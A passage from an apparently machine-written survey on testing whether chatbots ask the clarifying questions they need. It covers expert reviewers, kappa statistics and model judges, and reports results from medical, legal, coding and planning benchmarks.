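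Training experts doesn't guarantee that they will agree. *AIReg-Bench* (2025), which tests whether models can assess compliance with the EU's AI Act, gave its six legal experts a training session and had three of them mark each excerpt. Their agreement was moderate, which is too low for strong conclusions, according to the paper.

### Right given what was said, right given the truth

The last two items on the form can have different answers, which gives four kinds of result.

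| | Right given the truth | Wrong given the truth |
|---|---|---|
| **Right given what was said** | Tenant B reports an income of 1,900, and the model says no | A tenant with a child reports 1,350, the payslip shows 1,530, and the model says yes |
| **Not right given what was said** | The model tells tenant D no without asking about a child | The model tells tenant C no without asking about a child |

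A grader uses only the columns, so it passes tenant D's conversation and fails the one with the payslip. The bottom row also includes models that got all the facts but misapplied the rule, so the tester needs the reviewer's answer to the first item to distinguish them from models that asked too little.

In medicine, the correct diagnosis often depends on information that no conversation could reveal. Brodeur and colleagues had three internists, who hadn't seen AMIE's output, work out each patient's final diagnosis from eight weeks of records, including scans, laboratory results and specialists' notes. AMIE had only a text chat held up to five days before the appointment. Its top-ranked diagnosis matched the final one in 55 of 98 cases, and its full list included the final diagnosis in 88. Some of the misses were surely cases where the right answer wasn't yet knowable, so it is fairer to judge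 a chatbot's questions by whether its diagnosis was right given what was said in the chat.

### How far two reviewers agree

Suppose two reviewers mark the same 60 transcripts on whether the model learned enough to decide.

| | Second reviewer: yes | Second reviewer: no |
|---|---|---|
| **First reviewer: yes** | 27 | 6 |
| **First reviewer: no** | 6 | 21 |

They agree on 48 of 60, or 80%. But two people who marked at random would also agree quite often. Each reviewer says yes to 33 transcripts, or 55%, so by chance both would say yes $0.55^2 = 30.25\%$ of the time and both no $0.45^2 = 20.25\%$ of the time, 50.5% altogether. Cohen's kappa measures how much of the remaining distance they cover. With $p_o$ as the observed agreement and $p_e$ as the agreement expected by chance,

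$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1-p_e} = \frac{0.80-0.505}{1-0.505} \approx 0.60.$$

With only 60 transcripts, the 95% interval around this estimate runs from about 0.4 to 0.8, so the difference between 0.55 and 0.65 could easily be due to chance.

Kappa falls sharply when nearly all the marks are the same. If both reviewers had said yes to 48 transcripts and no to none, with the same 12 disagreements split evenly, they would still agree on 80%. But each would say yes 90% of the time, so chance agreement would be 82% and kappa would be −0.11. The low kappa reflects a real problem, because the reviewers were hired to find inadequate transcripts and never agreed on one.

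*DischargeBench* (2026) tests models that explain hospital discharge instructions. Two physicians and a model judge rated most of the conversations 4 or 5, so they agreed closely on the general level of quality but couldn't reliably rank the conversations.

Randolph's kappa can hide the problem because it fixes chance agreement at one half for a yes-or-no judgment, however often raters give each answer. Both of the invented pairs of reviewers above score 0.60. *Towards conversational artificial intelligence for disease management*, a 2026 study of AMIE in *Nature*, reports this statistic in its supplement because the specialists usually rated AMIE at least as highly as the doctors. Their kappa was 0.75 for how well the interviewer drew out the patient's past medical history, which corresponds to agreeing 87.5% of the time, and 0.91 for the presenting complaint. The choice is defensible, since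 Cohen's kappa can be very low even when raters rarely disagree. But two raters who each said "at least as good" at random 95% of the time would reach 0.81. The tester should publish the table of counts along with whichever statistic they choose.

#### When kappa is low

An analysis of the disagreements should start with whether they lean one way. If the first reviewer had said yes in all 12 disputed transcripts, kappa would barely change, at 0.61, but it would be obvious that this reviewer had a lower standard for "enough". *Useless but Safe?* (2026) reports an extreme case. Annotators judged whether simulated users' messages sounded natural, and a majority thought so for 82.1% of them, yet kappa was 0.06. The lopsided labels explain some of that. But individual annotators called anywhere from 11.9% to 100% of the messages natural, so they clearly weren't using the word the same way.

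Next, the reviewers should go through the disputed transcripts together and explain their marks. Some disagreements will be slips, but others will come from unclear wording on the form. For instance, one reviewer may have taken "enough to decide" to mean certain, while the other took it to mean likely. The tester can then rewrite the item, but has to measure agreement again on new transcripts because the reviewers will remember the old ones.

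What remains is real professional disagreement, and no rewording will remove it. More reviewers per transcript help here. If a single reviewer's reliability is 0.60, the standard Spearman–Brown formula puts the reliability of three reviewers' average at

$$\frac{3 \times 0.60}{1 + 2 \times 0.60} \approx 0.82.$$

At 0.30 it would still be only 0.56. If experts can't agree on an item after two attempts, it is better to report the range of their opinions than a score, and a tie-breaker would only hide the disagreement.

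### What the reviewers of CRAFT-MD found

CRAFT-MD, the test in which GPT-4 lost much of its accuracy when it had to question a simulated patient, is a useful early example of expert review, though its models date from 2023. Johri and colleagues chose 180 conversations about skin diseases, 45 for each of four models, drawn equally from three sets of cases. Every case had one most likely diagnosis. According to the results section, two dermatologists marked the conversations, 60 of them twice, and another dermatologist broke ties. (The methods section lists three markers and a fourth for ties.) At four minutes each, the 240 reviews would take 16 hours, close to the 15 or 16 that the paper reports.

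The dermatologists judged whether the model had obtained the relevant history in the case description, excluding examination findings and laboratory results. They also judged whether a single most likely diagnosis was possible when the model stopped asking questions.

| Model | Complete relevant history | Single most likely diagnosis reachable |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 71% (32 of 45) | 53% (24 of 45) |
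| GPT-3.5 | 31% (14 of 45) | 31% (14 of 45) |
| Llama 2 7B | 51% (23 of 45) | 36% (16 of 45) |
| Mistral-7B, version 2 | 9% (4 of 45) | 11% (5 of 45) |

GPT-4 was well ahead, though the margin of error on most of these shares is 13 to 15 points. In at least eight of its conversations, a complete history still left the diagnosis open. Perhaps the diagnosis in those cases depended on what a doctor would see or feel, which the history excludes and which matters a great deal for a rash. Llama 2 seems to have been better at collecting facts than at using them. It took a complete history more often than GPT-3.5 did, but its diagnoses were much less accurate across the full test.

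The second judgment doesn't depend on whether the model's own diagnosis was right, so it assesses the model's questioning separately from its reasoning. It roughly measures whether the model had enough information. But a model that kept asking questions long after the diagnosis was clear would also pass, so the judgment only detects when a model stops too early.

Hindsight may also have affected the marking. Two of the three markers named in the methods section had written 90 of the 100 cases in one of the three sets, so they would have known many of the answers. The question about history refers to the case description, so experts answering it were again partly checking a list of facts. The form had no place for a reasonable question about something the description didn't cover.

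The dermatologists also checked the simulated patient and the grader. The simulated patient gave relevant and complete answers 94.25% of the time, and the incomplete ones mostly followed messages containing several questions. The paper reports that the patient's answers were accurate 99.995% of the time when the case description covered the question. That would be one error in 20,000 answers, far more than 180 conversations could contain, so the figure is probably a mistake, though errors were evidently rare. The grader agreed with a dermatologist on 93.35% of diagnoses. Those diagnoses were made from the full case descriptions, so the result is weaker evidence of how well the grader judges the vaguer diagnoses a model might give after a poor conversation.

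### Specialists and AMIE

Google's studies of AMIE have used expert reviewers on a larger scale. In *Towards conversational diagnostic artificial intelligence* (Tu, Schaekermann and colleagues, 2025), AMIE and 20 primary care doctors consulted by text chat with actors playing patients in 159 scenarios. The actors played each scenario with both AMIE and a doctor, in random order. Three specialists in the relevant field then rated each case without knowing which consultation was AMIE's, and the researchers used the median of their ratings. The specialists rated AMIE higher on 30 of 32 scales, including every scale for history-taking. The two exceptions concerned invented information and whether to escalate the case.

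In a further experiment, Tu and colleagues had AMIE make diagnoses from the doctors' transcripts as well as its own. It did about equally well from both, even when they cut both sets off after the same number of turns. They conclude that AMIE was no better than the doctors at obtaining information but better at interpreting it. The specialists nevertheless preferred AMIE's history-taking. Its messages were longer and more structured, which may have made them look more thorough and may also have let the specialists identify who had written them. Or the specialists may have valued things that made no difference to the diagnosis. A tester needs separate measurements of experts' opinions of the questioning and of how useful the resulting information is.

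Later studies changed the format. In the disease-management study, three specialists again rated each case, and there were 21 doctors. Palepu and Schaekermann (2026), in *Advancing AMIE towards expert-level audio-visual clinical consultations*, describe a study of live video calls that used 100 scenarios and divided 300 consultations among AMIE on video, AMIE in text and ten doctors on video. Twenty other doctors rated the consultations on general scales and on detailed criteria written for each scenario. On the general scales, AMIE's history-taking on video was as good as the doctors' or better. On the criteria for each scenario, *Towards Expert-level Medical AI for Real-time Video Consultations* (2026) reports 86% for AMIE and 78% for the doctors. These criteria are probably the better guide to whether the right questions were asked, because they give reviewers less room to reward a pleasant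 manner.

The patients in both of those studies were actors. The clinic study by Brodeur and colleagues had 100 real patients. Eight internists reviewed the conversations, three to a case, and none reviewed a conversation they had supervised live. The supervisors never had to stop a conversation for safety reasons, but one did step in to clarify a patient's symptoms and rule out a possible emergency. The "dangerous" mark on the review form is meant for this kind of gap.

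### Criteria that physicians write in advance

Experts can also write down what a good reply should contain before the test begins. According to *Medmarks* (2026), 262 physicians from 60 countries wrote the criteria for OpenAI's HealthBench, which has 5,000 health conversations, most of them synthetic. It has 48,562 criteria, with a median of 11 per conversation, and GPT-4.1 checks whether a reply meets each one.

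Its successor, HealthBench Professional, has 525 cases selected from 15,079 conversations that clinicians had with a chatbot. According to *MDIA* (2026), a reply's score is the points it earns, minus deductions for faults, divided by all the positive points available. Replies that physicians wrote scored 0.437, so a model that scores 0.5 has done better than the physicians.

Both have the same limitation for testing elicitation, because the model writes only the next reply in an existing conversation. A criterion can reward a good clarifying question, but nobody answers the question, so the score can't show whether the model would have followed up or stopped at the right time. Adding up points also lets a model make up for a missed question by meeting other criteria. Suppose the criteria for tenant C give 8 points for asking about a child, 5 for stating the income limit correctly, and 3 for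 plain language. A reply that doesn't ask about the child and wrongly turns the tenant away still earns 8 of 16 points, or 50%, if it meets the other two criteria.

Long replies can earn points by covering every possibility without asking any questions. *InclusionMed* (2026) reports the length-adjusted score for HealthBench Professional, one of its tests. *ClinConsensus* (2026), a Chinese benchmark of 2,500 cases with 30 criteria each, gives no credit to a reply that meets fewer than 10 criteria, but any 10 are enough, so a reply can earn credit despite a dangerous omission. For an elicitation test, it would be better to fail the whole transcript for one such omission, whatever else the model did well.

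### When a model can stand in for the expert

In the legal audit, labelling all 26,910 chatbot responses by hand would have taken an estimated 31 weeks or nearly so of full-time work, so a language model labelled them instead. On 102 test responses, the two people who had designed the benchmark agreed with each other at a kappa of 0.78, and the model agreed with them at 0.62 and 0.59. That is good enough to show a broad trend across 23 chatbots, but it would be weak evidence for a claim about any single conversation.

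*LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026) reviewed 13 studies that correlated model judges' scores with experts'. The correlations ranged from 0.40 to 0.94, with a median of 0.69, and were highest on tasks with definite criteria and lowest on open-ended counselling. In the example closest to elicitation, GPT-4's scores had a correlation of 0.92 with experts' on Info-GatherQA, which scores information-gathering in the style of a medical school examination. However, a high correlation shows only that the judge ranks transcripts in roughly the same order as the experts. A judge that scored every transcript one point lower than the experts did would correlate perfectly with them but never give the same score.

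A model judge can also agree well with clinicians on average but poorly on the most important criterion. *AI Consilium* (2026) cites a comparison of five model judges with clinicians, in which even the best judge reproduced the clinicians' ratings on only some of eleven criteria, and combining the judges helped little. The paper concludes that researchers should validate a judge separately on each criterion. In *PatientAgentBench* (2026), a panel of models came within one point of clinicians' ratings 93% of the time on conversational quality and 79% on clinical safety, where its scores were 0.95 points lower on average. Clinicians were within a point of each other 63% to 93% of the time, depending on the criterion, so the panel compares well overall. Its lower safety scores don't affect a ranking if they are lower by the same amount for every model tested, but a fixed pass mark would fail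 conversations that clinicians consider safe.

A model judge can agree closely with experts and still miss a category they use. In *SycoEval-EM* (2026), simulated patients pressed models for treatment they didn't need. Two clinicians agreed almost perfectly on whether the model had given in, with a kappa of 0.94 on 95 conversations, and a panel of three models agreed with them just as closely. But the clinicians had another category, for models that avoided the issue. One clinician used it for 5.3% of the conversations and the other for 10.5%, while the panel never used it. On the form above, a judge might likewise mark needed and irrelevant questions well but never report a dangerous omission.

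Model judges may also favour text that a model wrote. In development tests for the disease-management study, Gemini 1.5 Pro chose generated treatment plans over the reference plans in 75% to 95% of comparisons, which the researchers attribute partly to a bias in the judge. Even a model judge that follows the experts' general trend can change a conclusion. When specialists decided which diagnoses were correct in the first AMIE study, AMIE's top diagnosis was right significantly more often than the doctors'. When Tu and colleagues used a model instead, the difference was no longer statistically significant for the top diagnosis, though it remained significant for longer lists.

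A model judge can reasonably take over a mark once it agrees with each expert on that mark about as well as the experts agree with each other, and uses each category about as often as they do. The agreement should hold for transcripts from every chatbot under test. For the other marks, experts and the judge can share the work. Suppose the judge marks 1,000 transcripts and finds that the chatbot knew too little in 30% of them. Experts then mark a random 100 of the 1,000 and find 34%, where the judge found 28%. The tester can add the six-point difference to the judge's 30% to get an estimate of 36% for the whole set, although most of the uncertainty comes from the 100 transcripts the experts marked.

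This correction works poorly for dangerous omissions, because a random sample of 100 transcripts may contain only one or two. Experts should read every transcript that the judge flags as dangerous and as many of the unflagged ones as the budget allows, starting with those where a missed question could do the most harm.

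## What tests of recent models have found

The newest models tested below are GPT-6.1 Sol and Gemini 3.8 Flash, in results that Tang and colleagues published in November 2026. Most of the other results are for older models, and a few are for models that were years out of date when the results were published. The older results are useful mainly for the kinds of mistakes they show.

### Do models ask at all?

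In November 2026, Zhang and colleagues published results for seven models on VagueBench, their benchmark of everyday requests made vaguer. One set of 250 requests kept its details but left the purpose vague, and the other also lost most of the details. The standard instructions didn't encourage the models to ask questions. The table shows how often each model's first message was a question.

| Model | Purpose vague | Purpose vague, most details missing |
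|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 1.6% | 10.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 8.8% | 8.4% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 2.4% | 3.6% |
| GPT-oss-120B | 2.0% | 3.6% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 1.6% | 2.0% |
| Qwen3-8B | 1.2% | 1.6% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.8% | 1.2% |

Not asking is often sensible in the middle column, because details such as "five bullet points" can reveal what the user wants. The low rates in the right-hand column are harder to justify. GPT-5.4 did at least respond to the missing details, asking questions about 27 of the vaguest requests and only 4 of the others. Claude Sonnet 4.6 asked questions about 21 of the vaguest and 22 of the others, so its questions seem to have had little to do with how much was missing.

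Guessing lowered the strongest models' scores less than one might expect. The vaguest requests contain under a fifth of the original information, yet GPT-5.4's answers to them scored 0.53 for covering the original information, compared with 0.58 when only the purpose was vague. This is presumably because a long answer can cover several possibilities at once. Qwen3.5-27B's score fell more, from 0.49 to 0.38.

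Earlier models also tended to give long, general answers. *InfoQuest* (de Oliveira, Martins and colleagues, 2025) tested small and mid-sized models, all now obsolete, on 500 opening messages that could each plausibly have come from either of two people with different goals. The most common failure was a long list of generic advice. When one user wrote about wanting connection, for example, GPT-4o-mini listed suggestions without asking about the user's circumstances. No model came close to full marks within ten turns, even though the simulated user gave hints after two unproductive turns. De Oliveira and colleagues expected larger models to do better overall but not to be more inclined to ask. The VagueBench results fit that prediction, since model size made no consistent difference.

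Coding agents rarely ask either. *Dialogue-SWEBench* (King and Flanigan, 2026) cites an analysis of real coding sessions in which agents sought clarification 1% to 2% of the time, while users corrected or rejected the agents' work 44% of the time. The paper's own benchmark, from June 2026, turns 500 real software problems into conversations. The agent gets a short opening message without the critical details, and a simulated user has the full problem report.

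GPT-5-mini fixed 34.3% of the problems with OpenHands, a standard coding agent that rarely asked for information. It fixed 54.2% with a version of the agent designed to clarify ambiguous points, and 58.8% when instructed to list the details it needed, mark the unknown ones and ask about them. All three versions had the same tools. The instructions may have improved other parts of the model's work besides its questions, but for each of the four models tested, the version that asked for the most information also fixed the most problems.

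GPT-5 scored 47.5% with the standard agent, much better than the smaller GPT-5-mini, but its 58.0% with the list of details was no better than GPT-5-mini's score. Being better at programming evidently doesn't always make a model better at finding out what the user wants. King and Flanigan found that GPT-5 sometimes asked many unnecessary questions or didn't follow up on a missing detail.

### Do they ask about what matters?

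Ask2Decide tells the model that its first plan counts, so it should ask before planning. Tang and colleagues ran four models on all 43 tasks, once with all the hidden facts supplied and once with those facts available only if the model asked. As before, a loss of 0 means a perfect plan and 1 is the worst score.

| Model | Questions per task | Loss with every fact | Loss when it had to ask | First plan impossible | Deciding facts obtained | Control facts obtained |
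|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 8.2 | 0.03 | 0.60 | 58% | 52% | 41% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 3.9 | 0.06 | 0.80 | 79% | 39% | 32% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 5.9 | 0.26 | 0.82 | 81% | 43% | 38% |
| GLM-5.3 Flash | 0.6 | 0.17 | 0.98 | 98% | 3% | 0% |

Every model lost more from having to find out the facts than from weaknesses in planning. With every fact supplied, only 5% to 28% of first plans were impossible. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash has the smallest difference between the two losses, but this doesn't show that it is the best at asking. It did worst when given all the facts, and because the loss can't exceed 1, it had less room to get worse.

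The three models that regularly asked questions obtained deciding facts 5 to 11 percentage points more often than control facts. When facts that the simulated user volunteered are excluded, GPT-6.1 Sol obtained 39% of the deciding facts and 27% of the control facts. Each model attempted each task only once, and the 95% intervals around the shares in the table are about 20 points wide, so any single model's preference could be partly luck. But all three models obtained deciding facts more often, which makes a weak preference for those facts more likely than none.

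On 17 of the large tasks, even this weak preference disappeared.

| Model | Deciding facts obtained | Control facts obtained | Loss with every fact | Loss when it had to ask |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 37% | 39% | 0.07 | 0.88 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 31% | 33% | 0.09 | 0.94 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 26% | 27% | 0.59 | 1.00 |

GPT-6.1 Sol asked an average of 11.2 questions on these tasks, compared with 3.3 on the easy ones, so lack of effort doesn't explain its failures. Part of the difficulty is that the rule against open questions forces a model to work out from the records which changes would upset its plan. Tang and colleagues suggest having the solver rank possible questions this way, which would also provide a baseline. Until someone runs that baseline, it is hard to say how far 37% is from what a good asker could achieve.

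Most of these differences disappear when models can revise rejected plans. After up to two revisions, the three models that asked regularly had losses between 0.42 and 0.45. Even GLM-5.3 Flash, which had asked almost nothing, saw its loss fall from 0.98 to 0.62. A tester who scored only the final plan would have missed most of GPT-6.1 Sol's lead.

#### Legal consultations

Older models showed a similar lack of focus in a study based on real conversations. For *LeCoDe*, Yuan, Song and colleagues (2026) collected 3,696 consultations with lawyers from Chinese short-video platforms. Annotators with a legal education marked about nine key facts in each consultation and rated each fact as critical (3 points), secondary (2) or non-critical (1). In one consultation, a caller's friend was in custody for stealing car tyres. The lawyer asked how many tyres were stolen, what value the police had put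 on them and whether the friend had earlier convictions. Yuan and colleagues contrast these questions with a model's question about the brand of the tyres, which the client couldn't answer.

The paper appeared in July 2026, but its models are much older. In up to ten rounds of questions, Qwen-max obtained 39.8% of the key facts, GPT-4 35.9% and GPT-4o 33.0%. Models built specially for law did worse, and some skipped the questions and went straight to advice. (Fine-tuning a small general model on questions about the key facts raised its share to 53.8%.)

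Yuan and colleagues also calculate the share of facts obtained with each fact weighted by its importance. Suppose a case has three facts of each kind, worth 18 points in total. A model that obtained only the three critical facts would have 33% of the facts but 50% of the points. GPT-4's weighted share was 37.2%, barely above its unweighted share of 35.9%, and the other models' two shares were just as close. These models therefore showed little preference for important facts, unless most of the facts in a case had the same rating.

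The recall figures probably make the models look somewhat worse than they were. The key facts come from real consultations between lawyers and clients, so a model gets no credit for a good question that the lawyer never asked. Those consultations also averaged about 30 turns, more than the models could use.

#### Hidden wishes for a website

In *ReqElicitGym* (Jin, Jin and colleagues, 2026), seven models interviewed a simulated client who wanted a website. The 101 cases contain 632 hidden requirements, divided fairly evenly among how users interact with the site, what it displays and how it looks. In the February 2026 results, the best model, DeepSeek V3.2, found 32% of the requirements. It found 48% of those about interaction and 46% of those about content, but only 1% of those about style, and no other model found more of the style requirements.

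A web designer would normally ask what the client wants the site to look like. The models apparently considered only what the site should do, and the client never volunteered anything. A rate this close to zero for all seven models is odd, and could also reflect a problem with the scoring. Jin and colleagues checked their automatic evaluator against experts, but they used interviews about booking systems for a salon and a ski resort, which may not have tested how well the evaluator recognises questions about style.

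### Do they stop at the right time and ask in the right order?

In August 2026, Huang and colleagues published results on MT-InfoSeek for models including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Flash. They gave the models logic problems with one to four missing facts and asked how many were missing. The models answered zero in only 0.6% of cases, but their answers were usually wrong when two or more facts were missing. When two were missing, their answers were too low more than four times as often as too high.

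The models were worse at naming the facts they needed. No model named the exact set more than 40% of the time when two facts were missing, or more than 20% when three were. Telling them how many facts were missing helped only a little. In the rent grant example, a model might predict that it needs two facts, ask about income and residence, and give its verdict without asking about a child.

When one fact was missing, models that asked good early questions tended to finish with enough information (a correlation of 0.60 across models), but when three were missing, the correlation was −0.05. Whether the model kept asking then mattered more. The correlation between the number of turns and finishing with enough information rose from 0.19 to 0.66 as more facts went missing, and reached 0.97 on one kind of gene-regulation problem. These correlations are rough because they compare a small number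 of models, and models that ask for longer may also be better in other ways.

A chatbot that asks a poor first question can usually still get the information it needs. Huang and colleagues compared conversations that began with a useful question with those in which the first question was not useful but the second was. For 12 of 14 models, the share of conversations that ended with enough information differed by no more than 5 percentage points between the two groups. This comparison makes the models look somewhat better than they are, because it leaves out conversations in which the second question was useless too.

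Models that mentioned the right missing facts in their written reasoning before the first question were more likely to ask about one of them next, even if their first question was about something else. Merely remarking that more information was needed made almost no difference, so a comment like "I may need more details" is little sign that a chatbot knows which details it needs.

#### Stopping too early, or never

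Models made both mistakes in the interviews about websites. Each client had about six hidden requirements, and the model could ask one question per turn for up to 20 turns. Jin and colleagues ran each model twice, once answering directly and once writing out its reasoning before every turn.

| Model | Turns, direct | Requirements found | Turns, with reasoning | Requirements found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
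| GPT-5.2 | 20.0 | 13% | 8.1 | 11% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 6.4 | 8% | 5.9 | 7% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 7.8 | 11% | 6.9 | 10% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 11.4 | 32% | 5.7 | 19% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 5.8 | 19% | 5.5 | 20% |
| GLM-4.7 | 3.9 | 15% | 4.5 | 20% |
| Qwen3 235B | 4.2 | 13% | 4.5 | 14% |

Without written reasoning, GPT-5.2 almost always used up its turns. It found hardly fewer requirements when it stopped after eight, so the extra twelve questions were nearly worthless. DeepSeek V3.2 also stopped earlier when it reasoned first, but it lost more than a third of what it had been finding. A turn limit or an instruction to be brief could therefore help one model and harm another. (The exact numbers call for some caution. With 20 turns in each of 101 interviews, GPT-5.2 would have asked about 2,000 questions, but another table in the paper lists 437.)

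Models trained to ask questions can still stop early. Pranav M R and colleagues trained assistants to clarify requests for images. When left to decide for themselves, the assistants asked questions in most conversations but stopped before using all the questions available, and the researchers judged that they asked too little.

Spreading questions over more turns often helped models on logic problems but led them to stop early on arithmetic ones.

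#### Order in clinical pathways

For the rent grant, a model can ask about income and residence in either order and reach the right verdict, but in a clinical pathway, an early finding determines which later ones are relevant. With pelvic pain, for example, the doctor needs to know whether the pain is acute or chronic before choosing an examination.

Huang and colleagues found that models reached the right recommendation more often when they followed the order of the pathway, even compared with models that obtained all the same findings in another order. The difference was larger when more findings were missing and when the list of permitted questions contained more irrelevant ones. Obtaining the findings still mattered most, and order generally came second.

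It isn't obvious why the order of the questions should matter once the model has all the facts. Not knowing the medical pathway could make a model both ask in the wrong order and misread the results, but that can't be the whole explanation, because the pattern persisted when the researchers gave the models the pathways word for word. Perhaps a model that asks out of order hasn't worked out which branch of the pathway the patient is on, even when it has been given the pathway.

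### Do they use the answers?

The models solved the logic problems when Huang and colleagues supplied all the missing facts, so their failures came from not obtaining those facts. But in twenty questions, as described earlier, some models made poor use of the answers they received.

After each reply in those games, Huang and colleagues estimated how much uncertainty about the target remained. For nearly every model, uncertainty fell quickly at first and then levelled off. The models could rule out most of the list but had trouble separating the last few similar candidates, and weaker models stopped making progress sooner.

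Late questions also tended to have no clear answer. For example, "Does it live in water?" has no clear yes-or-no answer for a frog. A reply of "can't say" is still useful, because the answer for a shark would have been a clear yes. Several of the stronger models did well despite asking many such questions, apparently because they used these replies to adjust their guesses. Weaker models may treat an unclear reply as a wasted turn. A chatbot could do the same when a tenant answers "sort of" to a question about whether a child lives with them.

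Legal advice is harder to judge, because high marks for advice are poor evidence that a model found out what it needed. In Yuan and colleagues' tests, DeepSeek-R1 obtained only 27.6% of the key facts but received the highest overall score for advice among the models they hadn't trained themselves, 62.2 out of 100. Qwen-max obtained 39.8% and scored 56.2. DeepSeek-R1 may have made better use of fewer facts, or the judge, GPT-4o-mini, may have given high marks to thorough advice whether or not it fitted the client. The paper reports good agreement between legal experts and a model judge, but names that judge as GPT-4o, not GPT-4o-mini.

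### How people compare as askers

Low scores are hard to interpret without knowing how people would do. Tang and colleagues had people answer the questions in Ask2Decide but not ask any of their own. In *Shoot First, Ask Questions Later?* (2025), Grand, Pepe and colleagues had people do both in a cooperative version of Battleship. One player, the captain, can't see the ships and on each turn must either fire at a square or ask a question. The partner sees the whole board but can answer only yes or no. Forty-two people played 126 games, and models then played the captain under the same limits on questions and shots.

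In these October 2025 results, GPT-5 matched or exceeded the average person. Weaker models did much worse. Llama 4 Scout won only 8% of its games against people. 18.5% of its questions, and 14.6% of GPT-4o's, could reveal nothing because the answer was already certain. Among people, pairs that asked more questions generally scored higher. Some pairs asked most of their questions before their first shot, while others alternated between asking and firing.

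Grand and colleagues then gave the models a program that samples possible boards, picks the most informative of several questions and helps choose when and where to fire. With it, Llama 4 Scout won 82% of games against people and 67% against GPT-5, at about 1% of GPT-5's cost. As Tang and colleagues note in discussing the game, the captain had to turn the answers into good shots as well as ask better questions.

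Battleship also shows how an unreliable answerer limits even a perfect asker. If the true answer is yes with probability $p$ and the partner gets it wrong with probability $\varepsilon$, the expected information gain in bits is

$$H(\varepsilon + (1-2\varepsilon)p) - H(\varepsilon).$$

People answered correctly 92.5% of the time. At that error rate ($\varepsilon = 0.075$), the best yes-or-no question, one for which both answers are equally likely, reveals about 0.62 bits instead of 1. A simulated tenant who misreports facts also reduces how much each question can reveal, so a tester should know the tenant's error rate before attributing failures to the model.

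The medical comparisons with AMIE and GPT-4o, described earlier, are also fairly favourable to models, apart from GPT-4o's weak follow-up on safety concerns. In all of these studies, asking questions was clearly part of the model's task. They don't show whether a chatbot is as likely as a housing adviser to ask a tenant for a needed fact without being told to ask questions.

### Why the results differ

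Test results can seem very different, with a model asking about one vague request in ten in one test and a model almost never mistaking an incomplete logic problem for a complete one in another. The difference is partly due to the instructions the model gets and partly due to the form the missing information takes.

| Test | What the model is told | What a gap looks like | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
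| VagueBench, Zhang and colleagues, November 2026 | Nothing about asking | A short request that still allows a general answer | Asks about 1% to 11% of vague requests |
| Ask2Decide, Tang and colleagues, November 2026 | To ask before planning | An outdated entry or missing rule in records that look complete | Obtains 3% to 52% of deciding facts |
| Logic problems, Huang and colleagues, August 2026 | To say how many facts are missing | A variable without a value | Says nothing is missing in 0.6% of cases |
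| ReqElicitGym, Jin and colleagues, February 2026 | To interview the client | A wish the client hasn't mentioned | Finds 7% to 32% of requirements |

The encouraging prompt described earlier made Qwen3.5-27B ask far more often, so the model could ask but usually didn't without it. Instructions don't always work, however. GLM-5.3 Flash averaged 0.6 questions per task in Ask2Decide, although it was instructed to ask first. The software around a model also affects how often it asks. *AM-Bench*, which ran five models in four agent programs in October 2026, found that rates of asking differed more between programs than between models.

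The kind of task explains much of the remaining difference in results. A logic problem can't be solved while a needed value is blank, and a model asked "How many facts are missing?" has a hint that some are. A model can give a reasonable list of Japanese restaurants in Palo Alto without asking any questions. In the planning tasks, the records may already contain a wrong return time for vehicle 1, so nothing looks missing.

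*AM-Bench* removes or blurs different parts of the same 48 computer tasks. When the goal was unclear, agents' completion rate was 57.2 percentage points lower than with the full instructions, partly because some stopped to ask. When the rules about what they were allowed to do were unclear, their completion rate was only 2.1 points lower, but they followed the rules 73.0 points less often. It is harder for an agent to finish a task without knowing what to produce than without knowing that a file is off limits.

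The researchers also estimated that if someone had answered the agents' requests, the answers would have let the agents finish much of the work they left undone but prevented few of the rule violations. The agents usually followed the rules when they knew them, so they presumably seldom asked about rules in the runs where they broke them.

The logic result also may not show that models recognised missing information. The 0.6% covers only incomplete problems, so a model that assumed every problem lacked something would have done just as well. On the planning problems in *QuestBench*, by contrast, models seldom said they were unsure. Those models were weaker, but they also had to raise the doubt themselves.

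The rent-grant test, which gives the model the rule, is closer to the logic problems than to everyday use. Because the rule mentions a limit on income and a condition on residence, the model can identify which facts are missing. A tenant who asks an ordinary chatbot the same question supplies no rule, and the chatbot can reply with a general description of rent grants. A good score on the test therefore shows that a model can find out the facts it needs when the prompt includes the rule. To learn whether it would do so for that tenant, a tester needs a second set of runs that omits the rule and uses a real benefit covered in the model's training data.

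## Testing whether a prompt or training improves the questions

A team whose chatbot asks too few questions can change its prompt, add a program that picks its questions, or train the model further. Any of these can make the chatbot ask more, but it is harder to make it ask about the right things without also questioning users who have already given enough information.

### Why models answer at once

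The usual explanation is that developers train chatbots mostly on single exchanges, one request and one reply, and reward direct answers. This training gives no reward for asking a question because nobody replies to it. Zhang and colleagues offer this explanation, and Zhao and colleagues similarly complain that most training treats every user's question as complete.

Neither group tests the explanation directly. A direct test would compare two copies of one model whose training differed only in whether it rewarded single replies or whole conversations. VagueBench offers indirect evidence: a prompt encouraging questions was alone enough to make Qwen3.5-27B ask far more often, but this doesn't show which part of its training had discouraged asking.

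Practice in longer conversations evidently isn't enough to get a model to ask questions if the training tasks differ from those in the test. CollabLLM, an earlier method, trains a model in conversations of several turns with a simulated user, on tasks such as editing documents and writing code. A small Llama model trained this way asked a question in response to 4.4% of the vaguest requests, compared with 1.2% before training.

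### What OpenAI and Anthropic want

In the October version of its Model Spec, OpenAI (2025) says an assistant should consider which actions depend on assumptions about the user's intent, and ask "clarifying questions as appropriate". The example is a user who asks an assistant to clean up their desktop and loses every file on it. The first Model Spec, quoted in *On OpenAI's Model Spec*, also listed asking clarifying questions "when necessary" as a default behaviour.

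*Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) says that Anthropic's Claude models should look for the most plausible interpretation of a request, reading it neither too literally nor too liberally, and ask for clarification when it is genuinely ambiguous. It also describes excessive caution as a drawback and says that Claude's behaviour may fall short of the document.

Both companies leave it to the model to judge when a question is worth asking. OpenAI's wording seems to fit missing facts better, because a deciding fact is one that the right action depends on. "Can I get the rent grant?" isn't ambiguous, so a model could follow the advice about ambiguity and still never ask about income.

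### More questions from a prompt

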